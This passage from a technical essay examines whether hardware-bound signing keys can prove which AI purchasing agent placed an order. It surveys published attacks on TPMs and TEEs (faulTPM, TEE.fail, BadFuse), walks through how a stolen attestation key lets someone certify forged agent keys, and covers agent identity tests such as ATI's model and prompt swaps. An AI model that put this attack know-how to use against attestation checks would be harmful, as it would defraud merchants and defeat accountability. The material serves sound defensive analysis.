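AMD's firmware TPM is a program on a small security processor inside the main chip. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues disturbed this processor's power supply so that it ran their code, which then extracted a secret unique to that chip. With the secret, they could decrypt everything the TPM had stored. The equipment cost less than $200, and with practice the attack took two to three hours of physical access. They demonstrated it on three machines with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 Ryzen processors.

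A PIN or a boot policy does not protect the key from this attack. The TPM checks these conditions before it uses a key, but the stored key's encryption does not depend on them, so a thief who decrypts the stored data bypasses the check. The agent's key x would be exposed even if its policy allowed signing only after an approved boot. The thief could probably also imitate the whole TPM in software, because the same stored data includes the keys that prove the TPM is genuine.

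Because the chip's secret never changes, Jacob and colleagues point out that someone in the supply chain could extract it before the computer reaches its user. The attacker would later need only a copy of the flash memory that holds the TPM's data and about 15 minutes to process it. Even if the furniture maker can account for its server since delivery, the merchant also has to consider everyone who handled the machine earlier.

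AMD could not repair existing processors with an update, because the fix requires changes to the hardware or its permanent start-up code. Jacob and colleagues recommend separate TPM chips for keys that should never leave the hardware, because in 2023 they knew of no attack that had recovered the complete state of such a chip. However, the timing results show that an attacker may still be able to recover individual keys from these chips.

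### Interception of the memory bus

A TEE encrypts the data it keeps in memory, but the encrypted data travels over exposed wires between the processor and the memory modules. Three attacks published in 2025 placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. All three exploit deterministic encryption, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Deterministic encryption always produces the same ciphertext from the same data and key, so an attacker who cannot decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats, or put an old value back.

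Battering RAM redirects memory addresses while the machine is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes that it evades processors' start-up checks for such redirection. The attack works on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. WireTap used an interposer to break the server version of SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

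TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the current generation. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built the attack device from standard parts for under $1,000. The attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including Ciphertext Hiding, a newer AMD feature meant to stop attackers from comparing encrypted values. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes three minutes but requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner can easily obtain.

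On Intel systems, TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, even from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The researchers then used a stolen key to pass Nvidia's attestation for protected GPU computing while the work ran without any protection. On AMD systems, the attack recovers secrets from inside the protected virtual machine, which would include the agent's signing key x if the TEE does the signing. Intel and AMD published advisories in response, according to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*.

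### A software attack on AMD attestation in 2026

Attackers do not always need physical access. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on EPYC Milan, the first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP.

In 2019 researchers showed that an attacker could load old, flawed firmware on an earlier AMD processor, steal its attestation key, and forge reports that claimed any firmware version. AMD therefore designed SEV-SNP to use a different key for each version, so that attestation could survive a break-in. The chip repeatedly hashes a secret root seed, T₂₅₅, so that Tᵢ₋₁ is the hash of Tᵢ. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives a key derived from Tᵥ. Someone who breaks version 10 can hash T₁₀ to get the keys of older versions, but would have to reverse a hash to get the key of version 11. Anyone with T₂₅₅ can compute the keys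 for every version.

Shen and Qin assume an attacker who administers the host and can rewrite its firmware, which a server's remote-management controller usually permits. They first ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not writing to them. Write access was enough to recover the seed, in a step they call BadFuse. One version of BadFuse is slow because it restarts the server for each of the seed's 256 bits, but it doesn't require special equipment or opening the case. In 2021, researchers had needed to tamper with the processor's voltage to get the same secret.

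AMD acknowledged the first step and issued a security brief in May 2026. Its reply about BadFuse quoted an internal expert who saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the earlier flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change. AMD's remedy was to let customers check through attestation whether a machine was running old firmware, but an attacker with the root seed can sign a report showing the newest version. The merchant therefore gains nothing by requiring current firmware from a Milan server and would have to reject Milan altogether. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on this generation.

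Other recent attacks on SEV-SNP, including RMPocalypse (2025), Fabricked (2026) and StackWarp (2026), break the isolation of virtual machines. AMD responded to such attacks with updates that raise the version number. A verifier can then reject machines that lack the update, provided nobody can forge the version.

### What a stolen attestation key makes possible

A thief who copies an agent's private key can sign as that agent until someone revokes the key. Someone with a stolen attestation key can generate keys for new agents and falsely certify them as hardware-bound.

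Suppose an engineer at the software firm has extracted an Intel server's attestation key. The engineer creates a new key pair, x′ and P′, in a file on a laptop. When a certificate authority sends its usual random challenge, the engineer writes a statement that the private key for P′ is inside a TEE running the approved purchasing software. The statement includes the challenge and the expected measurement, and the engineer signs it with the stolen attestation key. The authority's checks all succeed because the signature is genuine and the certificate chain leads to Intel. The software firm normally registers its customers' agents, so the request looks routine, and the authority certifies P′ as the key of the furniture maker's agent.

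The merchant's rule that orders above $10,000 need a TEE no longer protects the merchant. The engineer can use x′ to sign a $40,000 oak order on the laptop, give a colleague a copy of x′, or leave it in a backup. Premise 1 is false, but the evidence for it is as strong as it would be for an honest agent.

The engineer also didn't need physical access to the furniture maker's server. The attack works on any genuine machine of the right type, including a second-hand one at home, so physical security around the real agent doesn't prevent it. The engineer can use the same stolen key to sign attestations for any number of agents from unrelated developers. Revoking x′ stops only one of them. To stop the rest, the manufacturer has to revoke the attestation key's certificate, and every verifier has to check for the revocation.

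Even genuine attestations become weaker evidence, because the furniture maker can suggest that someone forged the one for its agent. A verifier can limit this by accepting only chips whose identities it recorded earlier. AMD's attestation certificates are specific to a chip, so a forger would then need the secret of a recorded chip.

### Which adversaries the hardware stops

The attacks fall unevenly on the people who might want x.

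| Adversary | Published attacks | What the hardware offers now |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | ROCA, from the public key alone; TPM-FAIL, over a local network | Good protection, if the chip has its updates and the owner has replaced weak keys |
| Code on the same host | TPM-FAIL | Good protection against copying on updated chips |
| Host administrator | BadFuse on EPYC Milan; other attacks on SEV-SNP that AMD has since patched | None on Milan against forged attestation; elsewhere it depends on updates |
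| Cloud provider | Everything open to a host administrator, and the memory-bus attacks if its staff handle the machine | Protection from its software, but little from staff with access to the hardware |
| Owner with physical access | faulTPM, EUCLEAK, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | Little from the affected TEEs and AMD firmware TPMs; more from separate security chips without known flaws |
| Hardware maker | None needed, because it certifies the attestation keys | None |

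Trusted hardware works best against the kind of attacker behind most of the recent thefts. Malware like Shai-Hulud, which reads files, cannot install an interposer. If the furniture maker is worried only about a remote thief and uses a current, updated chip, a copied key is a very unlikely explanation for the oak order.

The merchant faces more risk if the software firm runs the agent on a server in its own office. The firm then owns the server, administers it, and has physical access to it, so the hardware is weakest against the party that premise 3 is supposed to exclude. If the furniture maker owns the machine instead, it could extract its own key, place an order with the copy, and later claim that a thief placed it.

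### The manufacturers' reply

Makers of TEEs say they never promised to stop physical attacks. Shen and Qin describe the usual threat model for confidential computing as one that treats the host's administrator and all its software as hostile but excludes physical access. This is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The company mainly fears a hacked or curious administrator, and the provider's guards and access logs make tampering with the memory modules hard.

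Customers may not have understood the limit. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes exaggerated promises from companies large and small that use these products. The limit has also changed over time. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that someone tapping a machine's memory wires could see which addresses an SGX program used. It treated such tapping as part of the standard threat model, in which only the processor package and the protected program were trusted, and named the machine's own user as a likely attacker.

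The exclusion does not cover secure elements and TPMs. People buy these chips partly to protect keys on lost or stolen devices, so EUCLEAK and faulTPM defeat a protection the chips were sold to provide. Roche advises owners of affected YubiKeys to keep using them for logins, because phishing is a much more common threat than an attacker with a probe. That advice is sensible for logins, but signatures that the device's owner must not be able to repudiate require a chip without the flaw.

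Keeping the machine in an independent data centre answers the objection about physical access if three conditions hold. The company that runs the data centre must have no stake in the dispute, it must keep both the developer and the operator away from the hardware, and the merchant must have evidence that the attested chip is in that building. Ordinary attestation does not supply this evidence, so an attestation key stolen from a server elsewhere would work just as well. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which concerns assurance that a confidential virtual machine really runs in a data centre, is aimed at this gap. Independent custody also does not protect against software attacks such as BadFuse or against a dishonest data-centre company.

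Intel or AMD could certify a false attestation key, by choice or because a government compelled it to, and a thief who stole its root key could do the same. The merchant cannot detect this from one maker's evidence alone. It could require two signatures on each large order, one from a key in a TEE and another from a key in a different maker's HSM, with separate evidence for each, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

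The two devices must differ in more than their brand. TEE.fail worked against Intel and AMD with the same technique, and other companies sold products containing Infineon's faulty code under their own names. A TEE paired with a separate security chip is therefore better than two TEEs. Even this pair offers limited protection against an engineer who can spend an afternoon alone with both devices, so if the server is in the software firm's own office, the merchant would still want someone else to keep the hardware.

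## What counts as one agent instance

Even if no copy of x exists outside the chip, the furniture maker can still blame the forgotten test copy of its agent. If both copies could get signatures from the same chip, the test copy could have ordered the oak without anyone stealing a key. Under Premise 2, this can't happen because only one agent instance can use x. To test that premise, we need a clearer definition of one instance.

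### What a hardware key identifies

When a certificate names an "agent", it could mean any of five things:

- A device: one particular chip or server.
- A software image: the program files that run the agent, which are the same on every machine that installs them.
- A model: one set of weights, which thousands of unrelated agents may share.
- An agent configuration: a software image and a model, together with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of tools and other settings.
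- A running instance: one live copy of a configuration, with its own memory and history.

By itself, a hardware key identifies only the device, because any program with permission to use the key can make the chip sign. Remote attestation can also identify the software image and, with more work, the model and the rest of the configuration. It still doesn't distinguish one running instance from another, because two copies of the same configuration have identical measurements.

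In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated organisations whose agents send each other signed requests, and tested 14 attacks on them using five different language models to run the agents. One attack swapped an agent's model, another replaced one of its tools, and a third rewrote its system prompt. All three passed every identity check because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. Without further checks, every model swap succeeded, and only 27% of the prompt changes failed, because the model happened to refuse. Comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the prompt with approved values stopped all three attacks every time.

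The experiment shows that a key reveals little about an agent's configuration. The perfect score does not measure how well a merchant could catch a developer who lies about that configuration, because the checks ran in the same process as the agent, without trusted hardware, and nobody tried to falsify them.

### Many instances with one key

Companies often run many copies of a program to share the load, and they may want all the copies to have one identity. The Internet-Draft *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to do this. In the draft, a workload is one of a collection of instances with the same code and configuration, each running in a TEE. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Birkholz, 2025) lists AI models among the software that could be a workload.

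The instances all receive the same signing key, in four steps:

1. An HSM creates x and a wrapping key w, and encrypts x with w. A certificate authority certifies the public key P for the workload.
2. Each new instance creates a temporary key pair in its TEE, and its attestation report includes the temporary public key.
3. If a verifier approves the report, the HSM encrypts w with the temporary public key and sends it to the instance.
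4. The instance decrypts w and uses it to decrypt x.

If the furniture maker runs 50 purchasing agents this way, all 50 have x and the merchant sees a single signer. Premise 1 also becomes harder to defend, because x now exists in 50 TEEs as well as the HSM. Novak and Birkholz call this a "break-one-break-all" threat, since a leak from any instance compromises the others. They suggest giving separate keys to smaller groups or limiting how many instances share a key.

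Sharing a key makes sense when the copies are interchangeable. If 50 copies of a web server keep no memory, nobody needs to know which one answered a request. Copies of an agent also start out identical, but they diverge as soon as they read different messages. One copy may read that a workshop needs oak and order some, while the other 49 never see that message. To find out why the oak was ordered, an investigator has to identify the copy that ordered it and look at what it had read.

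Novak and Birkholz leave individual signing keys out of scope, but their design already gives each instance a unique temporary key, and the same procedure could produce a unique signing key. Each instance would create its key in the TEE, and the attestation report would include the public half. The authority would issue a certificate with an instance number and a start time, and would also need to record when the instance stopped. The software must not save the key to disk, or a later instance could load it.

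*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that interact across organisations, ties session tokens to one agent instance and makes them expire when that instance terminates. This controls which instance can log in, but a session token does not give the merchant a signed order.

### Restarts and rollbacks

Giving each instance its own key doesn't determine when one instance ends and another begins. Suppose the furniture maker's server reboots and the agent's software reloads its memory from disk. A TPM key survives the reboot. A key in a TEE's memory is lost unless the software has sealed it, meaning encrypted it under a key that the processor derives from its own secret and the software's measurement. Novak and Birkholz recommend sealing to save time, because the restarted software can recover x without contacting a verifier, but then no outsider has a record of the restart.

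It is reasonable to treat the restarted agent as the same instance if its saved memory is complete and only one copy of the agent loads it, because its history then continues without a gap or a branch. The merchant has no evidence that either condition holds unless the hardware or an independent party checks it.

In a rollback, somebody restarts the agent from an older state. Suppose the agent orders $40,000 of oak on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an administrator restores Monday's backup. The backup has no record of the order, so when the agent finds that the workshop is short of oak, it spends another $40,000. Both orders have valid signatures. Encrypting the backup doesn't prevent this, because Monday's file was genuine when the agent saved it.

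To detect a rollback, the system needs a counter that only increases and that an administrator cannot set back to an earlier value. Omega, an experimental system for running agents in TEEs, includes such a counter (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*). It attaches a counter value to every entry in an agent's long-term memory and checks the values when it reads the memory. If the counter has reached 60 but the newest entry on disk has the value 57, somebody has restored an old copy.

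### Why a signature counter misses a copied agent

Two copies running at the same time are harder to detect. Many security keys have a signature counter, which increases by one with each signature and is part of the signed data. A server that stores the last value flags the next signature as suspicious if its value is not higher. The table compares what the merchant sees when a thief copies the key after signature 40 with what it sees when somebody copies the agent at the same point.

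| Order | Counter if a thief copied the key | Counter if somebody copied the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent orders screws | 41 | 41 |
| The copy orders oak | 41 | 42 |
| The original agent orders glue | 42 | 43 |

When a key is copied to a different device with its own counter, the merchant receives the number 41 twice and knows that something is wrong, but not which order is the forgery. When copies of an agent use the same chip, the numbers run 41, 42, 43 and every signature verifies, because the counter records how many times the chip has signed, not how many programs are using it.

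The counter reveals a copied key only if the original holder keeps signing and the same merchant, or merchants that share records, see both sequences. If somebody clones a virtual machine along with its virtual TPM, both machines continue from the same counter value, and the merchant can detect them in the same way.

To catch a copied agent, the system has to tell the copies apart before their requests reach the chip. The signing service, the software between the agent and the hardware key that decides which requests the chip signs, could do this. Suppose every request must include a hash of the last signed message in the agent's memory, and an agent is copied just after signing message 40. The original submits the hash of message 40 and gets message 41 signed. When the copy also submits the hash of message 40, the signing service rejects the request because the hash of message 41 is now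 required.

This rule allows only one line of history to continue, but it may be the wrong one. If the forgotten test copy requests a signature first, the rule locks out the agent that the furniture maker uses. An agent that crashes after the chip signs but before it saves its memory also looks like a copy. An administrator who controls the signing service can give the copy the missing message, so the check has to run inside a TEE or an HSM.

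### Sub-agents and changes to a running agent

A purchasing agent may start one sub-agent to compare timber prices and another to place the order. Each has its own working memory, so each is a separate instance. If they all sign with the parent's key, the merchant cannot tell which one placed the order. In *InterSAGE*, a parent agent creates a child identity with its own limits, although limiting what a child may do is mainly a question of authority. Omega logs the launch and termination of every agent, so an investigator could determine which sub-agents were running at the time of the order.

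If a developer edits the system prompt without restarting the agent, the agent keeps its memory, so it is the same instance with a different configuration. Any certificate that describes the old prompt is then out of date, although the key still works. Memory is harder to certify because it changes with every message and nobody can approve all its possible contents in advance. A practical system measures the parts of the agent that should stay fixed and logs changes to the rest.

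### What a measurement can cover

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hash each part of an agent's configuration that it loads itself, including the harness (the software around the model), the system prompt, the code of local tools and the model's weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a measurement covers a TEE's initial code and configuration, so the system would have to measure the prompt again if it were edited later.

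*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that attestation evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it. For example, a timber merchant who receives the hash of a prompt learns nothing from it unless somebody trustworthy has read the prompt. Exact comparison is too strict for some parts. Novak and Birkholz point out that a routine firmware upgrade changes the evidence without making the workload less secure, and they want verifiers to tolerate such changes.

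An ordinary TEE doesn't fully protect a large model's weights. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a confidential virtual machine normally protects only the main processor's memory. The administrator could alter the approved weights in the GPU's memory after the TEE has hashed them. A confidential GPU prevents this. It has its own attestation key, which lets the virtual machine check that the GPU is genuine and has its protections turned on. The two then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way. This gives the merchant evidence that the weights the TEE measured produced the order.

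None of this works if the agent calls a model over the internet. The provider could replace the model with a cheaper version under the same name, and every hash on the furniture maker's server would stay the same. The survey therefore places external APIs and tools outside the trusted boundary. The provider could run the model in a TEE and attest to it. Otsuka and colleagues also discuss SVIP, which uses a model's internal activity as a fingerprint but requires the provider to return extra data.

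### Three systems with measured results

Omega, the Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) protocol and Binding Agent ID (BAID) are all designed to prove which agent configuration is running, but they rely on different things and were tested in different ways.

| System | What it relies on | Measured results | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Platform, part of Omega | AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 confidential GPU | 8.3 s to attest the platform, 15.6 s for the model, 1.6 s for the agent and about 0.2 s for a task's input and output | Averages over 100 runs of a prototype that lacked part of the planned isolation |
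| PTV | A TPM or Secure Enclave, with optional zero-knowledge proofs | About 187 ms to create a proof and under 5 ms to check it; proofs under 300 bytes | Preliminary prototype figures, given for illustration |
| BAID | Zero-knowledge proofs of program execution, and a blockchain | 15 to 40 s to create each proof and 14 to 93 ms to check it; proofs of 238 to 1,236 KB | Prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory |

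The Trusted Agent Platform runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues chose this design because a separate virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 of them per server. The platform keeps the agents' memories separate and starts an agent 181 times faster. It hashes the agent's code, policy and model only once, because they rarely change. For each task, it hashes the user's input, the policy and the result, then combines these with the stored hashes. Attesting the first task takes about 25 seconds, but later tasks could need only the final 0.2 seconds of that process.

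Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a report for request r and result d, a genuine Omega system had already computed d from r. This guarantees at least one such computation but does not rule out a second copy doing the same work elsewhere. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation is sound, and the design does not cover physical attacks, so an attack such as TEE.fail would break the guarantee. The prototype also ran without trusted boot and without AMD's hardware privilege levels, which are meant to keep agents away from the platform's own software.

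*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, combines a hardware key with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the proof might show that the hash of an agent's configuration matches the value its owner enrolled. A hospital could then check that a diagnostic agent has an approved configuration without seeing the model or any patient records.

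Damodaran aims to let an agent prove that it is running an authorised model, but he concedes that PTV does not detect whether someone has replaced or fine-tuned the weights after enrolment. It also misses changes in behaviour caused by prompt injection or by summarising a long conversation. A proof that a hash matches the enrolled value does not show that the enrolled model wrote the oak order. For high-stakes uses, Damodaran recommends a new attestation before each decision, but this helps only if the system measures the weights again each time.

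BAID does not use trusted hardware. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that a signing key identifies its holder but not the code being run, so they include a commitment to the program (essentially a hash of it) in the agent's identity. The agent's harness runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes a program and produces a proof that it turned certain inputs into a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program.

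BAID first proves that the owner's face matches a stored template and that the agent's settings match a record on a blockchain. Each later turn of the conversation adds a proof that the previous proof was valid, that the language model's reply came from the provider's server, and that the harness processed the reply correctly. Proving that a reply came from the provider's server does not show which model wrote it, so the provider could still swap models.

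Almost all the overhead is on the agent's side. The program ran for under 20 milliseconds in each phase, but proving a turn took 38 to 40 seconds. At that rate, a task with 100 turns would need over an hour of proving. Lin and colleagues found that proofs grow by about 250 KB per turn, so the last proof in that task would be about 25 MB. This proving time and proof size could be acceptable for a few large orders a day, but not for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions.

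BAID's chain of proofs establishes the order of turns in an agent's history, but it doesn't prevent that history from splitting in two. Suppose somebody copies an agent after its second turn, when the latest proof is π₂. The original and the copy can then each produce a valid third proof that includes π₂. To detect the split, an independent party would have to record the latest proof after every turn and accept only one successor to it.

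### A new key for each instance or one lasting key

A new key for each instance gives the most precise evidence. If instance 217 creates its key at launch and the key disappears at shutdown, every signature under that key came from instance 217, and an investigator knows which logs to read. However, every launch requires a new attestation, and the merchant has never seen the key, so it cannot tell that this customer has paid its last 40 invoices. Blocking a dishonest agent's key also achieves little, because the agent can return with another one.

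A lasting key lets an agent's reputation, good or bad, follow it, which is why Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, wants an agent's identity to be permanent. But after two years, one key may have signed for dozens of software versions, several models and many restarts. A good record under last year's model is weak evidence of how the current one will behave.

The furniture maker could use both a lasting key and a new key for each instance. The lasting key would sign a certificate for each new key, giving the instance number, start time and measurement. The merchant would check the oak order against the instance's key and the payment history against the lasting key. Since the lasting key could certify two instances running at once, the merchant would also need a list of launches and shutdowns kept by someone other than the furniture maker.

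How much this precision matters depends on the dispute. Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility must rest with the person or organisation behind an agent, because an AI system has no legal status of its own. If the furniture maker has agreed to pay for orders from any copy of its agent, blaming the test copy is no defence, and a lasting key is enough. The individual instance matters more when the copies have different permissions, such as when the test copy was never allowed to spend money.

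### Many identities from one chip

Hardware binding ties a key to a chip, but it doesn't limit how many keys the chip can create. A TPM can create thousands because it can store them, encrypted, on the computer's disk. If the merchant offers $5,000 of credit to every new purchasing agent with a hardware key, a fraudster with one server could create 200 keys, each with genuine attestation, and take $1 million of timber. Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack.

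Drake proposes a registry to make such attacks expensive. It resembles the domain name system, with a central authority that sets rules, operators that maintain databases and competing registrars that enrol agents. When an agent enrols with a TPM, the registrar checks the chip's endorsement key and hashes the key's public half to get a fingerprint of the device. It then checks with the operator whether the fingerprint already belongs to another identity. Within one namespace (a section of the registry), a device is permanently limited to one identity, though an identity can use several devices.

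With this rule, the fraudster needs 200 devices. Drake says that the cost would make large-scale fraud economically infeasible, but this depends on what each identity is worth. The registry accepts USB security keys, which cost a few tens of dollars. At $50 each, 200 of them cost $10,000, which is little compared with $1 million of timber. The rule should work much better against spam, where a false identity may earn only a few cents.

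The rule still allows a device to have a separate identity in every namespace, and any organisation with a domain name can apply to run a namespace. A dishonest organisation could also issue many identities for one device within its own namespace. Whoever controls a cloud server can create any number of virtual TPMs, so Drake puts these in a lower trust tier. Permanence also harms honest users, because the buyer of a second-hand server could not enrol its TPM under a new identity in a namespace where it was already enrolled.

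The registry does not establish premise 2 either. Within a namespace, fifty agents on one server would have to share the identity tied to that server's TPM, and an identity with several devices could be active in several places at once. An owner can irreversibly lock an identity to one device, which stops copies on other machines from using it but not a second copy on the same machine. There is little practical experience with the registry. Drake's own registrar, 1id.com, is in beta and reports just over 20 enrolled test identities.

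### The cost to privacy

A permanent device fingerprint lets different services recognise the same machine. If the furniture maker's agent asks two rival merchants for quotes, the merchants could compare fingerprints and learn they are bidding for the same customer. Drake limits this by keeping fingerprints out of public lookups and requiring registrars to delete records of token requests within 24 hours. An agent can also prove its trust tier without revealing its identity.

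Drake's privacy rules weaken the defence against Sybil attacks. That defence relies partly on verifiers comparing fingerprints to notice when one device has identities in several namespaces, but most relying parties never receive the fingerprints. A merchant who learns only that a customer has a TPM cannot tell whether 200 requests came from 200 machines or from one.

Using a different pseudonym for each service is a compromise. The TPM 2.0 specification includes an optional method called direct anonymous attestation, in which an issuer checks a chip once and gives it an anonymous credential. The chip can then use the same pseudonym every time it deals with one merchant and an unrelated pseudonym with another. As long as the issuer gives each chip only one credential, the merchant can allow one account per chip without learning which chip it is. However, the merchant could not find out from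 its competitors whether the same chip had defrauded them.

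## Keys that the developer cannot reach

Even if the merchant can show that x never left its chip and that only one agent instance was using it, the furniture maker can still say that an engineer at the software firm placed the oak order. The engineer could have done this without a copy of x, because the firm wrote the program that sends requests to the chip. If the firm also runs the server, an engineer can log in and send a request directly.

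Premise 3 rules this out if the agent has exclusive control of its key. Exclusive control means that no person, including whoever wrote or deployed the agent, can obtain a signature except through the agent's attested code (the code whose measurement the hardware has signed). The definition covers only signatures, so an agent can have exclusive control of its key on a machine that the developer can switch off.

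### Four powers over a key

A developer may have any of four powers over an agent and its key:

- Reading the key: the developer can copy x and sign anywhere.
- Using the key: the developer can make the chip sign a text of the developer's choice.
- Changing the code: the developer can replace the program that decides what the chip signs.
- Stopping the machine: the developer can switch it off or disconnect it.

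Making a key non-exportable only stops the developer from reading it. Running the agent in a TEE with no administrator login also stops the developer from using the key directly, but this achieves little if the firm can change the code. An engineer could install a version that signs whatever the engineer types, use it to sign the oak order, and then reinstall the original. Exclusive control therefore requires that the developer cannot read or use the key, and cannot change the code alone.

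Some companies hold keys for other firms' agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a 2026 survey, describes one called Turnkey, which keeps each key in a TEE and checks every request against a policy, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. Customers can change the policy quickly, which helps when an agent misbehaves. But an engineer at the software firm who can edit the policy could permit an order, have it signed, and then restore the old policy. The merchant would need to know who could edit the policy on the day of the order.

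### The TEE_HEE experiment

In October 2024 a team from the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project linked to the Ethereum research group Flashbots, tried to build an agent that its developers could not impersonate. The agent, TEE_HEE, had an account on X and an Ethereum wallet. The team was responding to agents such as @truth_terminal, whose operators copied a model's replies to X by hand. Followers could not check whether the operators had copied the replies faithfully or written the posts themselves.

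The team ran TEE_HEE in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with no administrator login. The wallet was simple, because the program generated the private key inside the virtual machine and never released it. The X account was harder to hand over because a human had opened it and knew the password. The program took it over in three steps:

1. It asked the developers for the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. It checked that the account had none, generated a new password and changed the old one.
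2. It logged in to X with a browser running inside the virtual machine, changed that password too, and made the Cock.li account the contact address. It then removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
3. It obtained an access token from X, which let it post without the browser, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Right after changing the passwords, the program requested an attestation that included the name of the X account. The published code made this request only after the takeover, so the attestation was evidence that the takeover had happened.

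Each removal in step 2 closed a way for a developer to regain access. A phone number can receive a password reset, a connected app has its own token for posting, and an open session needs no password. The token from step 3 would not have been enough without the password. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, on Flashbots' forum, describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers let a TEE program post one message from their X accounts and could withdraw its access at any time from X's settings page. That was a sensible protection for the volunteers, but a developer who kept an agent's password could withdraw the agent's access in the same way.

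Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* dates the launch to 29 October and explains how outsiders could check the attestation. Phala makes dstack, the software that ran the virtual machine. The attestation covered the hash of a configuration file, which named the program to run. The file also contained API keys, so the team couldn't publish it. Phala instead wrote a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden file had the right hash and named the right program.

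This evidence had gaps. The proof tested only the line with the program's name, so outsiders couldn't see whether other hidden lines changed how the program started. Nobody could yet rebuild the whole operating system image from source and get an identical copy. In the attestation that Phala printed, two of the three registers that should describe the kernel and its start-up files contain only zeros, as they would if nothing had been recorded. The measurements may have been elsewhere, but Phala does not explain the zeros, and a careful verifier would have asked about them.

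Nous Research acknowledged gaps in the guarantee. TEE_HEE sent its requests to a language model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, and the team trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter or the model's provider could have written the posts. Staff at X or Cock.li could presumably have reset the passwords. The developers could also switch off the only machine running the agent, and they had programmed the agent to release the account credentials to them after seven days.

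About half an hour after the team introduced TEE_HEE, somebody created a cryptocurrency token named $TEE, which soon had a nominal value of $45 million. Phala claimed that the attestation made it easy to verify that the token had no link to the agent or its developers. The attestation could support this claim about the agent, whose code was public, but not about the developers, who could have created or bought the token with their own wallets.

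### What later systems changed

TEE_HEE's developers could not correct its code while it was running, and its keys depended on one machine. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a later version of dstack that changes both. A key service, which is a group of servers running in TEEs, derives each application's signing key from a root key. It gives the signing key only to a TEE running an approved version of the application. The list of approved versions is stored in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain according to fixed rules.

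To update an agent under this system, the developer submits the hash of the new version to the contract. Designated approvers, who might include developers, security auditors and users, then sign it. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to the list, and the key service starts giving the agent's key to the new version. An engineer acting alone can still write a malicious version but cannot get the key for it, and the blockchain keeps a public record of every approval.

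The drawback is that x is no longer bound to one chip. In the simplest version of the key service, every server has a full copy of the root key, so an attacker who breaks into one can calculate the keys of all applications. Another version splits the root key into shares, so an attacker has to compromise a set number of servers to recover it, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it. Zhou and colleagues, who built both, say they rely on each TEE only to check the server's software, not to keep the key service secure, but this is credible only for the split version.

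The newer dstack also encrypts secrets such as API keys separately, which should let developers publish the configuration file that TEE_HEE's team had to hide. Anyone can rebuild dstack's operating system from source and compare hashes. If this is impractical for an application, dstack compiles it inside a TEE that already runs the verified operating system. Zhou and colleagues treat developers and administrators as possible attackers, but they exclude attacks on the hardware and support their security claims mainly by working through an example.

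The table compares the developer's powers under four arrangements, assuming that nobody breaks the hardware.

| Arrangement | Read the key | Use it directly | Change what it signs | Stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM in a server that the developer runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TEE signing service whose policy the developer can edit | No | Yes, after editing the policy | Yes | Yes |
| TEE_HEE in its first week | No | No | No | Yes |
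| dstack with independent approvers | Only by compromising the key service | No | Only if enough approvers agree | Yes, for machines it runs |

### Indirect routes back to control

A developer who has lost direct access to a key may still control what it signs through updates, the agent's inputs and memory, the model provider, the key service or account resets. The merchant needs evidence about each of these routes.

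The merchant needs a history of approved software versions, because the version running today may not be the one that signed the order. A blockchain record supplies this history and the approvers' public keys, but it doesn't show who controls those keys. If all the approvers work for the software firm, the firm can approve any version by itself. At least one approver whose consent is required should therefore be independent, and somebody independent should read the source code of each version, since comparing hashes does not reveal a hidden signing command. A simpler method is to give each version a new key and destroy the old one. Later versions then cannot sign with the key that signed the oak order, but the merchant has to accept a new key after every update.

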